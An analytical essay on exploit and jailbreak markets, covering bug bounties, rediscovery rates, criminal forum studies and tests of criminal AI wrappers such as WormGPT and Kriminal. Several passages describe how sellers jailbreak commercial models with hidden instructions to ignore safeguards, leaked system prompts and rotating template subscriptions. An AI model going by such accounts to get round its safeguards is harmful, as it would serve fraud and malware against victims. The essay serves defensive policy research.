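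The 5.7% and 12.7% figures measure different things, though people often compare them. Ablon and Bogart's 5.7% is a yearly rate of rediscovery for a stock of secret flaws. Herr and colleagues' 12.7% is the share of reported flaws that someone reported again in whatever time was available. That time was often short, because nobody can find a flaw again once the software's maker has fixed it. If makers had fixed flaws more slowly, the share would probably have been higher.

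The flaws differed too. BUSBY's developers looked for flaws that would support a reliable exploit for government customers. Many people who report browser flaws use automatic testing tools, which tend to find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private developers and public bug hunters find different flaws because they look in different places and use different methods. Herr and colleagues also distinguish rediscovery from a "bug collision", in which a flaw known to only one party becomes public. BUSBY's records measure collisions, so if a rival government had found one of its flaws and kept quiet, the flaw would have counted as undiscovered.

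The 5.7% figure is also lower than the other RAND results imply. Ablon and Bogart estimated the average life of 6.9 years with a model in which exploits expire at a constant rate, which would be about 13% a year. Part of the gap probably comes from how they calculated the 5.7%. It is the median across years, so a few years with many discoveries hardly affect it, and it covers a wider set of exploits, including some whose status was unknown. A single yearly rate based on the RAND data should probably be closer to 13% than to 6%.

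Other traders report much shorter lifespans for exploits. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of the exploit supplier Exodus put the average at about one year and the maximum at three. In the RAND data, exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders also lasted only 1.4 years on average. Perhaps the outsiders sold flaws that were easier to find, or had also sold them to others.

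The estimated value of a bounty depends heavily on which figure is used. The table below applies the formula from the earlier worked example to a flaw that would last 12 months if nobody reported it. It uses the time until an exploit stops being secret as a rough guide to how soon attackers would find the flaw.

| Evidence | Average life of a secret exploit | Rate of discovery | Attacker use averted by buying and fixing the flaw at once |
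|---|---|---|---|
| BUSBY's exploits overall | 6.9 years | 0.012 a month | 0.8 months |
| Exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders | 1.4 years | 0.060 a month | 3.4 months |
| Exodus's experience | 1 year | 0.083 a month | 4.4 months |

Buying a flaw looks like poor value on the RAND average unless the flaw is very dangerous, but a purchase does more than five times as much good on Exodus's figure. Nobody in this debate has good data on what attackers find and keep secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND study, and adds that the study's collection is small and may be unusual.

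### What bounties buy

*Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) explains that companies use bounties because security expertise is expensive and flaws are varied. A company that pays by result can draw on far more people than it could employ. Individual payments are mostly small. In the Chrome figures Allodi cites, most outside contributors earned between $500 and $1,000. Hard targets bring higher payments. Bilge and Dumitras mention a 2012 Google contest with prizes of up to $60,000 for exploits against Chrome.

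Duplicates waste some of this effort. Ablon and Bogart cite a 2013 study by Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, which found that others had already discovered between 2.25% and 5% of the flaws reported to reward programmes. Herr and colleagues report rates several times higher. A high rate is partly good news for the public, because it suggests that criminals could have found the same flaws and that the bounty got them reported in time, but it also means more unpaid work for the finders.

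Bounty hunters often switch products in search of quick rewards, according to research by Maillart and colleagues cited by Ablon and Bogart. A new programme should therefore find the easy flaws quickly and then slow down, unless the company raises its rewards or attracts new hunters. A fall in reports might mean that the product has become safer, or only that the hunters have moved to other products.

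Bounties probably do little to deplete the exploit stockpiles of governments and their suppliers. If BUSBY's researchers and the public were mostly finding different flaws, a company could fix thousands of reported flaws and leave most of BUSBY's exploits working. Bounties are more promising against ordinary criminals, who are more likely to use the same tools as the bounty hunters.

These rates all date from when people and fairly simple automatic tools did the searching. AI should raise them, especially if many people run the same few models on the same code. An early example of the problem was ClusterFuzz, Google's testing system for Chrome, which generated so many duplicate records that Herr and colleagues had to correct their first published estimates. Those estimates had been about three percentage points too high for both Chrome and Firefox.

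The effect of AI on prices is harder to predict. AI makes flaws cheaper to find, which increases the supply and should lower prices. But each flaw also stays secret for less time, so a government that wants uninterrupted access has to buy replacements more often. For bounty programmes, the cost of checking reports could grow faster than the cost of rewards. A company can avoid some of that cost by running the same AI tools on its own code first and paying only for flaws the tools miss.

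### Brokers and their customers

The top of the market is very different from a criminal forum. In 2012, a new exploit sold for between $5,000 and $250,000, according to industry sources that Bilge and Dumitras cite. Buyers sometimes paid in instalments that stopped if the software's maker released a patch. By 2026, advertised prices for phone exploits were far higher. *Former L3Harris Trenchant boss jailed for selling hacking tools to Russian broker*, a news report, describes a Russian broker, Operation Zero, that offers millions of dollars for flaws in iPhones, Android phones and messaging apps. The broker claims to resell only to the Russian government and Russian companies.

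Labour explains little of these prices. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had found into a working exploit. Ablon and Bogart think most of the price reflects scarcity and what the exploit is worth to the customer. One development team told them that its customers were happy if an exploit lasted 12 months, and that it preferred its exploits to stop working after about 18 months so that it could sell new ones.

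A broker may not pay the prices it advertises. The case of Peter Williams, a former manager at a US defence contractor, provides rare evidence of actual payments. CyberScoop identifies the contractor as Trenchant, which made hacking tools for the US government and its close allies. Over about three years, Williams stole eight components of these tools and sold them to Operation Zero.

According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams signed several written contracts with the broker for an initial payment and further payments for continued support. A release with the same title from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, puts the total value of the contracts at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. Williams received $1.3 million, or roughly $160,000 per component, compared with $500,000 if the broker had paid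 in full. The gap suggests that sellers should be wary of quoted prices, but it doesn't prove that brokers exaggerate them, because the components may not have been complete exploits.

The thefts ran from April 2022 to August 2025. Williams kept dealing with the broker even after an FBI interview about the missing tools. In October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets, and on 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. Williams also had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, watches and jewellery. Official accounts differ on restitution. The District's prosecutors say the judge ordered $1.3 million, while the Justice Department says the court set a hearing on the matter for May. Williams admitted that the thefts had cost the employer $35 million.

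The US Treasury Department announced sanctions on the buyer, Operation Zero, the same day in *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026). The sanctions also cover its owner and five associated people and companies, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that this was the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against the theft of trade secrets. The Treasury sanctioned a second zero-day broker at the same time, according to CyberScoop. The Treasury says that Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to text reproduced on the security forum MalwareTips.

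A better bounty would not have prevented this, because Williams had not found the flaws and could not have reported them for a reward without exposing the theft. The case shows the risk of stockpiling exploits. Trenchant meant to sell these tools only to a short list of governments, but one trusted employee was able to sell them to a hostile broker for a small fraction of what they had cost the company. The legal risk that should deter such sales evidently didn't deter Williams, even after it had become concrete.

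### Which findings should hold for jailbreaks

The trade that Allodi studied depended on users who patch slowly. Half of the new exploits in kits first went on sale more than 294 days after the flaw became public, and customers still paid for them. It's hard to imagine the same trade in ten-month-old jailbreaks of a hosted model, which has no unpatched users. Sellers of jailbreaks need techniques that the company either doesn't know about or can't block without annoying its customers.

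The surge in attacks after disclosure also depends largely on slow patching. If the company has already blocked a jailbreak, most attempts to use it after disclosure should fail, unless variations still work. Publishing a way to remove an open-weight model's safeguards is closer to the software case, and in one respect worse, because people who want an uncensored model will never install the patch.

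The link between price and use seems more likely to hold for jailbreaks. Criminals used the cheap, much-discussed exploits most, and that pattern doesn't depend on how victims update their computers. If so, a free prompt that circulates widely should worry an AI company more than an expensive one with few buyers. Exploit kits are also a good precedent for wrappers, since both sellers maintain a service and their customers need little skill. However, jailbreaks have no close equivalent to the public CVE number, so buyers of single prompts should find it even harder to tell good ones from bad.

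Ransbotham and colleagues' result should partly hold for jailbreaks. A private sale keeps a technique from people who would have copied it, and this should delay misuse as it did for software. The delay is more useful if the company uses it to build a fix that also stops close variations.

None of the published rediscovery rates applies directly to jailbreaks. Rates from crowded public programmes are probably a better starting point than BUSBY's, because many people try to jailbreak the same few models and anyone who can write can take part. The true rate could well be higher than Android's 21.9%. Ablon and Bogart observe that disclosing one flaw often leads people to similar ones, which should be even more common when a small change of wording can produce a new jailbreak.

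Jailbreaks may also stop working without anyone reporting them. Some of BUSBY's exploits failed on newer versions of a program because the developers had rewritten the code for other reasons. AI companies replace their models often, and each new model may break old jailbreaks by accident, which limits what a bounty can achieve. Insiders are a risk however quickly companies patch. An AI company or contest organiser that collects working jailbreaks has its own stockpile, which an employee could sell, as Williams did.

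## What criminal forums show

If the economic theory is right, single jailbreaks should be cheap and short-lived, and criminals should prefer to pay for maintained services. Researchers can check this on criminal forums, where members advertise, complain and ask for help in writing. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used the archive of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre for *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, the fullest study so far of how forum members talk about AI. They found a lot of interest in jailbreaks, but little sign that beginners gained much from them. Several security companies describe a trade that is maturing fast, though some of their own figures are closer to the Cambridge findings than to their headlines.

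### The Cambridge study

The archive, called CrimeBB, holds more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. Hughes and colleagues searched it for AI terms, from product names such as "Claude" to broad words such as "prompt" and "model", and collected every thread with a match. They then dropped threads that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This left 97,895 threads, running to 10 December 2025. Many had little to do with AI, because a single matching post brought in the whole thread.

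To follow trends, they used a topic model, which groups threads with similar content. They judged 11 of the resulting 122 topics to be about AI. The AI topics never had more than 100 threads a month. That figure is certainly too low, because the model leaves out threads it can't place, including 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI. The trends are more trustworthy than the totals, although a new subject with only a few threads could be missing.

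Hughes and colleagues also read 3,203 threads closely. They took 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 spread across the topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 by looking for discussion of AI-assisted coding. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. The model's picks were longer and more detailed than the random threads, but about a fifth were irrelevant, and on their own they would have made AI coding look far more common than it was. The model also nearly always put threads in the wrong category. The study's conclusions therefore depend on human judgment, with the random samples as a check.

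The title refers to two imagined futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person can buy a largely automated criminal gang as a kit. In "vibercrime", AI writes code for people who can't write their own, which brings in more beginners but leaves cybercrime as a business much as it was. Hughes and colleagues found modest signs of both, and mainly advise governments and companies not to panic.

### Criminal chatbots and short-lived jailbreaks

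Until late 2024, developers advertised new chatbots for criminals on most of the major forums, and many members asked for free access. Hardly anyone described using one successfully. Members complained that the products couldn't write working code without a lot of expert help. After one widely reported chatbot left the market, people who said they had developed it called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said that anyone could do as well or better with a well-known jailbreak. They had a motive to play it down, since they were also complaining about press attention, but sceptical members had already reached similar conclusions.

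From early 2024, forum members talked less about these products and turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. This worked at first, but by late 2024 many were frustrated because methods had become hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many members thought that the Chinese company DeepSeek put weaker safeguards on its models than American companies did. Others shared old jailbreaks for models that run offline. Those jailbreaks keep working because nobody updates the models, but the models were slower and much less capable.

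Forum members wrote that jailbreaks last a week or a few days, but nobody timed them. The figure also covers only jailbreaks discussed on forums anyone can join. AI companies can read those forums too, so a jailbreak that one careful group keeps to itself could last much longer.

If the figure is right, a bounty for a jailbreak already circulating on an open forum prevents only a few days of use. Forum data can't show how much longer unpublished jailbreaks would have lasted.

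Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) records how forum members explained the shortage. They told people who wanted Claude jailbreaks that the easy public prompts were gone, and that new ones were expensive to develop because the accounts used for testing eventually got closed. This is consistent with bounties speeding up defence, but better training, stronger classifiers and more account closures would have the same effect without bounties, and the forum evidence can't separate these causes.

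Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, quote a forum member's reply in May 2025 to someone offering to pay for a Claude jailbreak. The member said one would be hard to get because the developers had recently offered $15,000 to $20,000 for one. This is only one post, and the member was unsure exactly what the offer covered, but it suggests that some criminals know about developers' bounties and treat a large one as a sign that the model is hard to break.

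### Who gained from AI

Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used criminal chatbots to learn hacking or to build working tools. Forum members said that users needed some programming knowledge to ask for the right thing and to notice wrong answers. Beginners could more easily use the ready-made scripts that members sell or give away. When someone posted an AI-assisted attempt to hide malware from antivirus software, another member joked that opponents like that would make a malware analyst's job easy.

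AI was more useful in businesses that already depended on high volume and low profit, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. Most of the people using it this way used ordinary commercial products. Much of what they wanted, such as generic code or filler text for a website, looks innocent by itself, so safeguards would have had little reason to block it.

Safeguards mattered more for harassment. In 2023, one seller charged $1 a picture for fake nude images of real people. Hughes and colleagues take this business as a sign that most people couldn't easily make such images themselves, and suggest tracking its prices to measure how well safeguards work. Prices would be a rough guide at best, because they could also fall when more sellers enter the market.

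These forums had no visible trade in agent exploits up to the end of 2025. Hughes and colleagues found no practical discussion of attacking other people's AI systems, apart from some talk of badly made AI-written websites. Members mostly repeated news stories about such attacks.

Another count suggests that most fraudsters rarely discuss AI. For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud-related boards on a large English-language dark-web forum, covering 2018 to January 2026. Only 1,102 of them, or 0.3%, mentioned AI, and 62% of those were on the hacking board. The board about banks had three mentions and the one about money laundering had five. Even on the hacking board, AI came up in only about 1% of posts and comments, so the paper's claim that AI "saturates" the boards where people share knowledge seems much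 too strong. The count doesn't measure how many people use AI, though, since a money launderer could write every email with ChatGPT and never mention it on the forum.

### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their sample to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them for signs of change. The new total implies about 11,000 matching threads a month in 2026, up from about 2,600 before, though wider collection could explain part of the increase.

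From January, many forum members began using Claude for ordinary programming, as legitimate developers were doing. Beginners complained that they still couldn't get anything useful out of it. More experienced people finished projects with AI but couldn't sell them. Many reported falling prices and less freelance work. AI seems to have helped so many people at once that few gained an advantage.

Jailbreaking remained a major concern, but the methods became more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues think this is because AI companies were having some success in blocking simpler ones. If so, sellers of wrappers should benefit, because beginners who can't follow a complicated method may pay someone to run it for them.

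Members also increasingly advertised and asked for AI "skills". Among developers, the word often means packaged instructions for an agent to do a particular task. Buyers could copy these, as usual, which would be a problem for sellers. But "skills" may also mean expertise for hire. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a rise since January 2026 in offers to hire or work with people who know how to use AI, including advertisements for prompt engineers.

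Fraud by sellers increased too, mostly through fake offers of access to Claude. This is expected in a market for lemons when many inexperienced buyers arrive at once. Dupont and colleagues suggest that the police could deliberately add to the fraud by flooding forums with bogus AI products, so that buyers stop trusting the real ones. This might work well against beginners, but experienced criminals could retreat to sellers they already know, and anyone could switch to a free uncensored model.

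The sample ends a month after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was suspended for part of that month. The sample therefore shows very little about how criminals have used the strongest models since.

### What the security companies counted

Some companies describe the trade in much stronger terms. Google, which tracks posts and advertisements on underground forums, says the market for illicit AI tools "has matured in 2025" and made crime easier for people with few skills. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* says the barrier to entry "has collapsed". Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026) has the most detailed figures, and ZeroFox's *Flash Report* (2026) covers the days around the release of Fable 5. The table compares these two with the reports by Rapid7 and ReliaQuest.

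| Company | What it examined | Figures it gives | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | Advertisements and price lists, to mid-2026 | Some prices; no counts of posts or sales | Security software and monitoring |
| ReliaQuest | Forum discussions, mid-2026 | Prices; no counts | Threat detection and response |
| Group-IB | Dark-web forums and Telegram, 2019 to 2025 | Posts by year, jailbreak posts by quarter, prices, an estimate of customers | Threat intelligence; simulated attacks on clients' AI systems |
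| ZeroFox | Forum and Telegram posts, June 2026 | A handful of posts; no prices | Dark-web monitoring and threat intelligence |

None of these companies counted completed sales, or crimes that buyers went on to commit.

Group-IB's *Weaponised AI Is Powering the Fifth Wave of Cybercrime* reports a 371% rise since 2019 in new forum threads with AI terms in their titles. Nearly all of the rise came after the release of ChatGPT, when the count went from 4,592 in 2022 to 24,084 in 2023. It rose slightly to 26,134 in 2024, then fell to 23,621 in 2025. These figures are consistent with a burst of excitement followed by steady interest, and don't show a trade still growing quickly in 2025.

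Group-IB's figures for jailbreaks are small and inconsistent. In *Weaponized AI*, the quarterly counts of posts containing or selling jailbreak prompts add up to about 214 between January 2024 and September 2025, or roughly 30 a quarter. The total for the first nine months of 2025 almost equalled that for all of 2024. But on a promotional web page, Group-IB gives a figure of 251 by the end of September 2025 and calls this almost twice the 2024 total. That number appears to come from a different chart, where it is the number of jailbreak posts about OpenAI's models since 2021. The lower figures are more believable because they come with the quarterly data and do less to help the company sell its services.

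Group-IB also found at least three sellers running unrestricted chatbots on their own servers, and estimated that together they probably had more than 1,000 customers. Subscriptions cost $30 to $200 a month, so 1,000 customers would bring in $30,000 to $200,000 a month, a good income for a few people but a small market.

Group-IB's most useful example is a subscription to jailbreak templates for several mainstream models. A seller offered a template on a Russian-language forum in October. By December, defenders had added it to public lists of rules for detecting attacks, and within weeks the seller released a second version with new methods. Group-IB concludes that fixed rules can't keep up, and offers its own testing and intelligence services as the answer. It may well be right about the rules, but the example also shows that the seller had to keep updating the jailbreaks to have anything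 to sell. When jailbreaks stop working quickly, buyers have a reason to pay for replacements, so the subscription is good evidence for the prediction that criminals would pay for maintained services.

A set of jailbreak instructions costs about $30, according to Group-IB. A seller would need 500 customers at that price to match the $15,000 reward that the forum member thought Claude's developers were offering. Most cheap instructions probably wouldn't qualify for such a reward, so raising it wouldn't take many of them off the market.

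ZeroFox's evidence is much thinner. A day after Fable 5's release, a forum member claimed to have bypassed its restrictions on security topics and posted the method. ZeroFox found no offers on Telegram of jailbreaks for Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5, but it found some for older Claude models. It reported the claims without testing them. Even if the method had some effect, it may have overcome only the model's own refusals and left the separate classifiers in place. The posts do show that criminals took an interest in a new model almost immediately.

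ReliaQuest and Rapid7 are closer to the Cambridge view than their business interests might suggest. ReliaQuest says that jailbreaks for leading models still circulate but have become less reliable, so many criminals are moving to uncensored models. It concludes that imperfect safeguards are worth having because they push criminals towards weaker tools. Rapid7 warns that the trade is not a stable or mature market, and dismisses most of the smaller brands as disposable labels. Even the best-known brand, WormGPT, closed in August 2023, and unrelated sellers have used its name since.

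The reports differ on how useful uncensored models are to criminals. Early in 2026, Check Point Research found that people who tried to run their own were often disappointed. Forum members estimated the cost of a good system at $5,000 to $50,000, and one seller of attack tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". A few months later, ReliaQuest described a lasting shift towards local models. The models may have improved in between, or the two companies may have been watching different kinds of criminals, since a small model that writes good scam emails may still be useless for malware.

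### Why the accounts disagree

Advertisements cost almost nothing to post and don't show how many people buy the product. The security companies mostly recorded advertisements, prices and mentions. Hughes and colleagues looked for reports of successful use and for guides by other members, and found few. In a smaller study, Dupont and colleagues found 27 criminal AI products in 50 threads, but 21 of these came up only once or twice, a sign that most attracted little interest. Sellers also tend to add AI to their descriptions of older products. Sophos describes a long-established attack tool whose seller advertised a new connection to Claude, which made the tool more convenient but added no new method of attack.

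The forums in the Cambridge study are open to anyone, so professionals could be trading better goods in private groups. The study by Dupont and colleagues is a partial check, because it also covers forums that vet their members. Of the 163 threads they selected from 21 forums from January to July 2025, 73 came from two of the vetted forums. Even so, they concluded that criminals were still at the stage of curiosity and experiment. Their study is small, and it ends before the changes that Hughes and colleagues saw in 2026. One of the three researchers also works for Flare, the security company that supplied the data, though a company that sells threat intelligence would hardly gain from such a calm conclusion.

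Undercover analysts make all forum data harder to interpret. Security companies and governments send people to pose as criminals, who have to post regularly to keep their cover. Dupont and colleagues say an unknown number of the messages they studied may come from such analysts. Some of the apparent demand for criminal AI could therefore come from analysts rather than criminals.

The most capable criminals may not appear in forum data. In January 2026, Check Point Research revealed VoidLink, a sophisticated malware framework. Its analysts first thought a team had spent several months building it. They then learned from files the developer had accidentally left exposed that one person had used a commercial AI coding tool to write more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. Without that mistake, the analysts might never have known that the developer had used AI. The developer already knew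 a great deal about security, so the case supports the view that AI helps skilled people most. But it also shows that serious criminals can gain a lot from AI without leaving any trace on a forum.

Hughes and colleagues recognise this problem, and they argue reasonably against drawing strong conclusions from the silence. When a new criminal method works, people usually start selling tools, guides and support for it, and the researchers saw no such trade in AI tools for running attacks. They also point out that anyone who could demonstrate real gains would win status and customers.

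This argument is weaker for jailbreaks. A guide to running fake accounts can stay useful after hundreds of people have bought it, but a jailbreak becomes less effective the more it is used, so someone with a good one has a strong reason to keep it secret or hide it inside a wrapper.

Falling interest is also ambiguous, because the number of threads can drop whether a method succeeds or fails. Discussion of automatic article writing peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the methods worked and people no longer needed advice. They interpret the decline in talk about criminal chatbots as disappointment. They have good reason to treat the two differently, since members reported successes with article writing and hardly any with the chatbots.

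## Products put to the test

Forum members often complained that the chatbots sold to criminals didn't work. Several outside investigators have since bought these products, prompted them or read their code, and mostly found ordinary models under new names. It is less clear how useful the products are, because most investigators tried to identify the underlying model and tested little else.

### Purchases in 2023

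The oldest and most thorough tests are in *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The study, named after its term for a malicious application built on a language model, examined 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, dating from November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 listings offered such an application, and they advertised 14 services in total. The other 198 in the study's total of 212 were free chatbots that people had set up on the public hosting platforms Poe and FlowGPT.

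The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by paying. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took payment and delivered nothing, and the seller of DarkBERT became suspicious and refused to deal with them. Three failures in ten payments is a high rate even for a market where buyers can't judge quality before paying, though some sellers may have guessed that the buyers weren't criminals.

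To find out which model each product used, the researchers read the source code where they had it and watched the traffic between product and server. For three services they also trained a classifier on 15,114 responses from six candidate models. They found that the services and the free chatbots used eight models between them, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two versions of Claude and two open-weight models. BadGPT, which cost $120 a month, passed requests, apparently without any jailbreak, to GPT-3.5, which anyone could use for free at the time.

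The researchers then gave every product the same 31 requests for malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites, three times each. Most of the requests came from the sellers' own demonstrations. The researchers used automatic checks to see whether the code compiled, whether the emails were easy to read, and whether common security tools flagged the results. The best service, EscapeGPT, produced code that compiled in 67% of attempts, and the worst, XXXGPT, in 5%. Price was a poor guide to performance, as Evil-GPT cost a flat $10 and did far better than the more expensive BadGPT.

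Lin and colleagues asked for exploits for two known flaws in a call-centre program and received 50. Of these, 22 compiled, but none worked. Most of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. A few exploits did work against a practice program deliberately filled with weaknesses.

The phishing material was no better. The researchers showed 83 people genuine and fraudulent messages. The participants recognised 78% of the phishing emails generated by these products, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5, so the older emails were apparently more convincing. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. The participants were unusually wary, since they also suspected more than a third of the genuine emails, and they couldn't see the senders' addresses. Both problems applied equally to the old and new emails.

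All these models are now obsolete, so the tests can't show what a wrapper could produce today. Three of the nine services stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024. Those three had relied on models that answered such requests without a jailbreak, so there was no jailbreak for anyone to report or fix. Two more services had lost their websites by March.

### What later products ran on

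*WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) describes how the security company Cato Networks got access to two of the chatbots that have reused WormGPT's name. The original ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021. One of the newer chatbots passed requests to xAI's model Grok, along with hidden instructions telling Grok to ignore its safeguards. The other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Both chatbots wrote a phishing email and a script for collecting passwords from a Windows computer. Simonovich doesn't report running the scripts.

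The choice of model determines who can stop the seller. According to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, Simonovich thought xAI could in theory recognise the hidden instructions and cancel the seller's access, though the seller might return with new ones. Mistral cannot stop someone who runs Mixtral on their own computers. Cato also found a larger service, Nytheon AI, that combined several legitimate models behind a single set of hidden instructions, according to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*.

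By 2026, investigators could learn much of this from a seller's public website. For *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026), ThreatDown, which sells malware protection, examined the code and network records of the storefronts WormGPT, Kriminal, DadGPT and Xanthorox. All four depended on ordinary commercial suppliers. ThreatDown concludes that most criminal AI consists of wrappers, resold access, or scams whose sellers take payment and disappear, and that models trained from scratch for crime are extremely rare.

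Kriminal is the chatbot with a public price list that Todd described. Its seller told forum members that it was not someone else's model with a jailbreak added. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the website's code listed Grok as the main model for every conversation, and Mistral and Llama models for some specialised tasks. The site also offered Claude for long documents, though the code didn't show how the seller obtained it. When the researchers asked the chatbot what it was, it answered Grok 4, but the code listed versions of Grok 3. ThreatDown sensibly treats such answers as only suggestive.

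ThreatDown overstates Kriminal's capability when it says the service gives criminals frontier AI for the price of a Netflix subscription. Kriminal's main model, Grok 3, was about eighteen months old by then, and the researchers don't report testing how well Kriminal did any criminal task. They also argue that such services are hard to shut down because each supplier sees only its own part of the business. This is true of the payment company and the web host, but xAI receives every request to the main model, each with the same block of hidden instructions, so it should be able to find this customer if it looks.

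In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tried to use one product, Xanthorox, as a criminal would. They found that it could write malicious code that a criminal might use directly or build into something larger. This is more worrying than finding a model's name in a website's code, but it doesn't show how much Xanthorox would add to what someone able to use that code could already do.

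The investigations also showed that sellers hide their prompts badly, although wrappers are supposed to stop buyers from copying the jailbreak. Lin and colleagues recovered the prompts of 54 of the 55 free chatbots that concealed them, Cato obtained them from both WormGPT products, and Kriminal supplied its own when the researchers asked. The seller of the Grok-based WormGPT then tried to prevent further leaks, but Cato obtained the new version too.

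An AI company could use these leaks to learn exactly how a wrapper jailbreaks its model. A month of Kriminal costs $12.99, much less than a bounty, so bounty money is better spent on techniques that nobody openly sells as a service.

### Claims that nobody tested

Some of the most alarming products are known only from their advertisements. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) gives Cato's account of the attack tool built on jailbroken Claude models. In March 2026, a newcomer to a Russian-language forum posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude, saying the aim was to earn trust. In June, the same person announced a tool that supposedly scans a website for flaws and delivers a finished report in under ten minutes. According to the announcement, it combines Claude Opus 4.8 with the Chinese model GLM-5 and 14 existing scanning tools.

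Maor relies on the seller's posts and reports no test of the tool. The seller was still offering free access to the first fifty testers and looking for business partners, so there is no sign that anyone had paid. If the tool does work, it also matters how much Claude contributes, because anyone can run the scanning tools without it.

The seller also claimed to have used a leaked copy of Claude Fable 5's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Maor says this prompt is the main thing stopping Fable 5 from writing malware and considers the leak enormously significant. But copying the instructions does not disable the model's training or the separate classifiers, which Anthropic counts among its main safeguards.

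Researchers at Sophos ran one small test of Luciferus, the subscription service that Markovic reported on. Its seller claims to run a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, but the researchers suspect, with low confidence, that it is Qwen, an open-weight family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, and it supplied code with an explanation in Russian. They didn't run the code, so the test shows only that Luciferus will answer a request for malware, as any uncensored model should, and not how good the answer is.

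Trellix's *Weaponized AI: The Commoditization of Cybercrime* (2026) says that criminals are already using services of this kind, but most of its evidence is sales material. The seller of MessiahGPT claims to have trained a model from scratch with no notion of harm. The seller of APEX AI claims the product can plan a whole ransomware attack starting from a target's web address. Trellix, which is also a security company, says it can't verify either claim and doesn't know whether a third product, DarkGPT, is a retrained model or a wrapper.

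The only tangible evidence comes from a seller with an apparently related product, also called APEX-AI. The seller published an exploit, supposedly written by the product, for a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR that had been public since 2025. In an advertisement, the same seller admits that the product is ordinary AI and warns that serious work requires a user who knows how to use it. These statements are believable because sellers rarely discourage customers, and they fit the forum evidence that beginners gained little.

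Trend Micro found that DevilGPT mainly collects other AI tools in one place and has no unlocked model of its own. Rapid7 notes that there is little independent evidence of what GhostGPT, a chatbot sold through Telegram, can do.

### Who paid

Customer and payment records are more informative than advertisements, and a few have become public. In December 2026, Kommersant reported on a study by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University that examined the leaked source code of one service. More than 4,000 people had registered, and about 200 had bought access.

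The 200 customers got access to an open-weight Mistral model with instructions to play an AI without limits. It composed its answers from public articles about computer security. The seller had advertised automatic scanning of a target's network and viruses that rewrite themselves to avoid detection, but neither function existed.

This is only one service, and a seller who can't protect the source code of a hacking product may be less competent than most. But the numbers don't depend on the seller's honesty, and they suggest that the count of registered users, which sellers like to publish, can be twenty times the number of customers.

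Kriminal's home page advertised more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, according to ThreatDown. Even if both figures are true, users sent an average of about eight messages each. At the listed price of ten cents a message, all 18,400 would have cost $1,840.

The best-known revenue estimate for a criminal AI product seems to contain a mistake. Lin and colleagues found 84 payments to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They valued the 0.2414 bitcoin received at $26,783 and the 2.41 ether at $1,542, for a total of $28,325. Those values imply prices of about $111,000 per bitcoin and $640 per ether, but that summer bitcoin never reached $32,000 and ether cost over $1,500.

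The two dollar values look like the prices of one bitcoin and one ether. If so, the revenue was 0.2414 × $26,783 + 2.41 × $1,542, or about $10,200. That is roughly $120 per payment, close to the €109 a month that the study lists as WormGPT's price. The seller may have used other addresses, but the known income was enough to support one person for a few months. Some of it may have come from customers who, like the researchers, paid and received nothing.

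### Prices

The table gives advertised prices, with what outsiders established about each product. The percentages are the share of attempts that produced code that compiled.

| Year | Type of good | Advertised price | What outsiders established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Wrappers on GPT-3.5 | EscapeGPT $65 a month; XXXGPT $90 a month; BadGPT $120 a month | 67%, 5% and 22% in tests by Lin and colleagues |
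| 2023 | Access to older OpenAI models that needed no jailbreak | Evil-GPT $10; WolfGPT $150; DarkGPT $0.78 for 50 messages | 57%, 52% and 65% in the same tests |
| 2023 | Hosted uncensored model | FreedomGPT $10 for 100 messages | 21% in the same tests |
| 2023 | Chatbots of unknown content | FraudGPT €90 a month; WormGPT €109 a month; BLACKHATGPT $199 a month | Researchers paid and received nothing |
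| 2025 | Jailbreak instructions | About $30 a set | Advertisements only |
| 2025 | Chatbot on Telegram | WormGPT 4 $50 a month | Security researchers analysed it |
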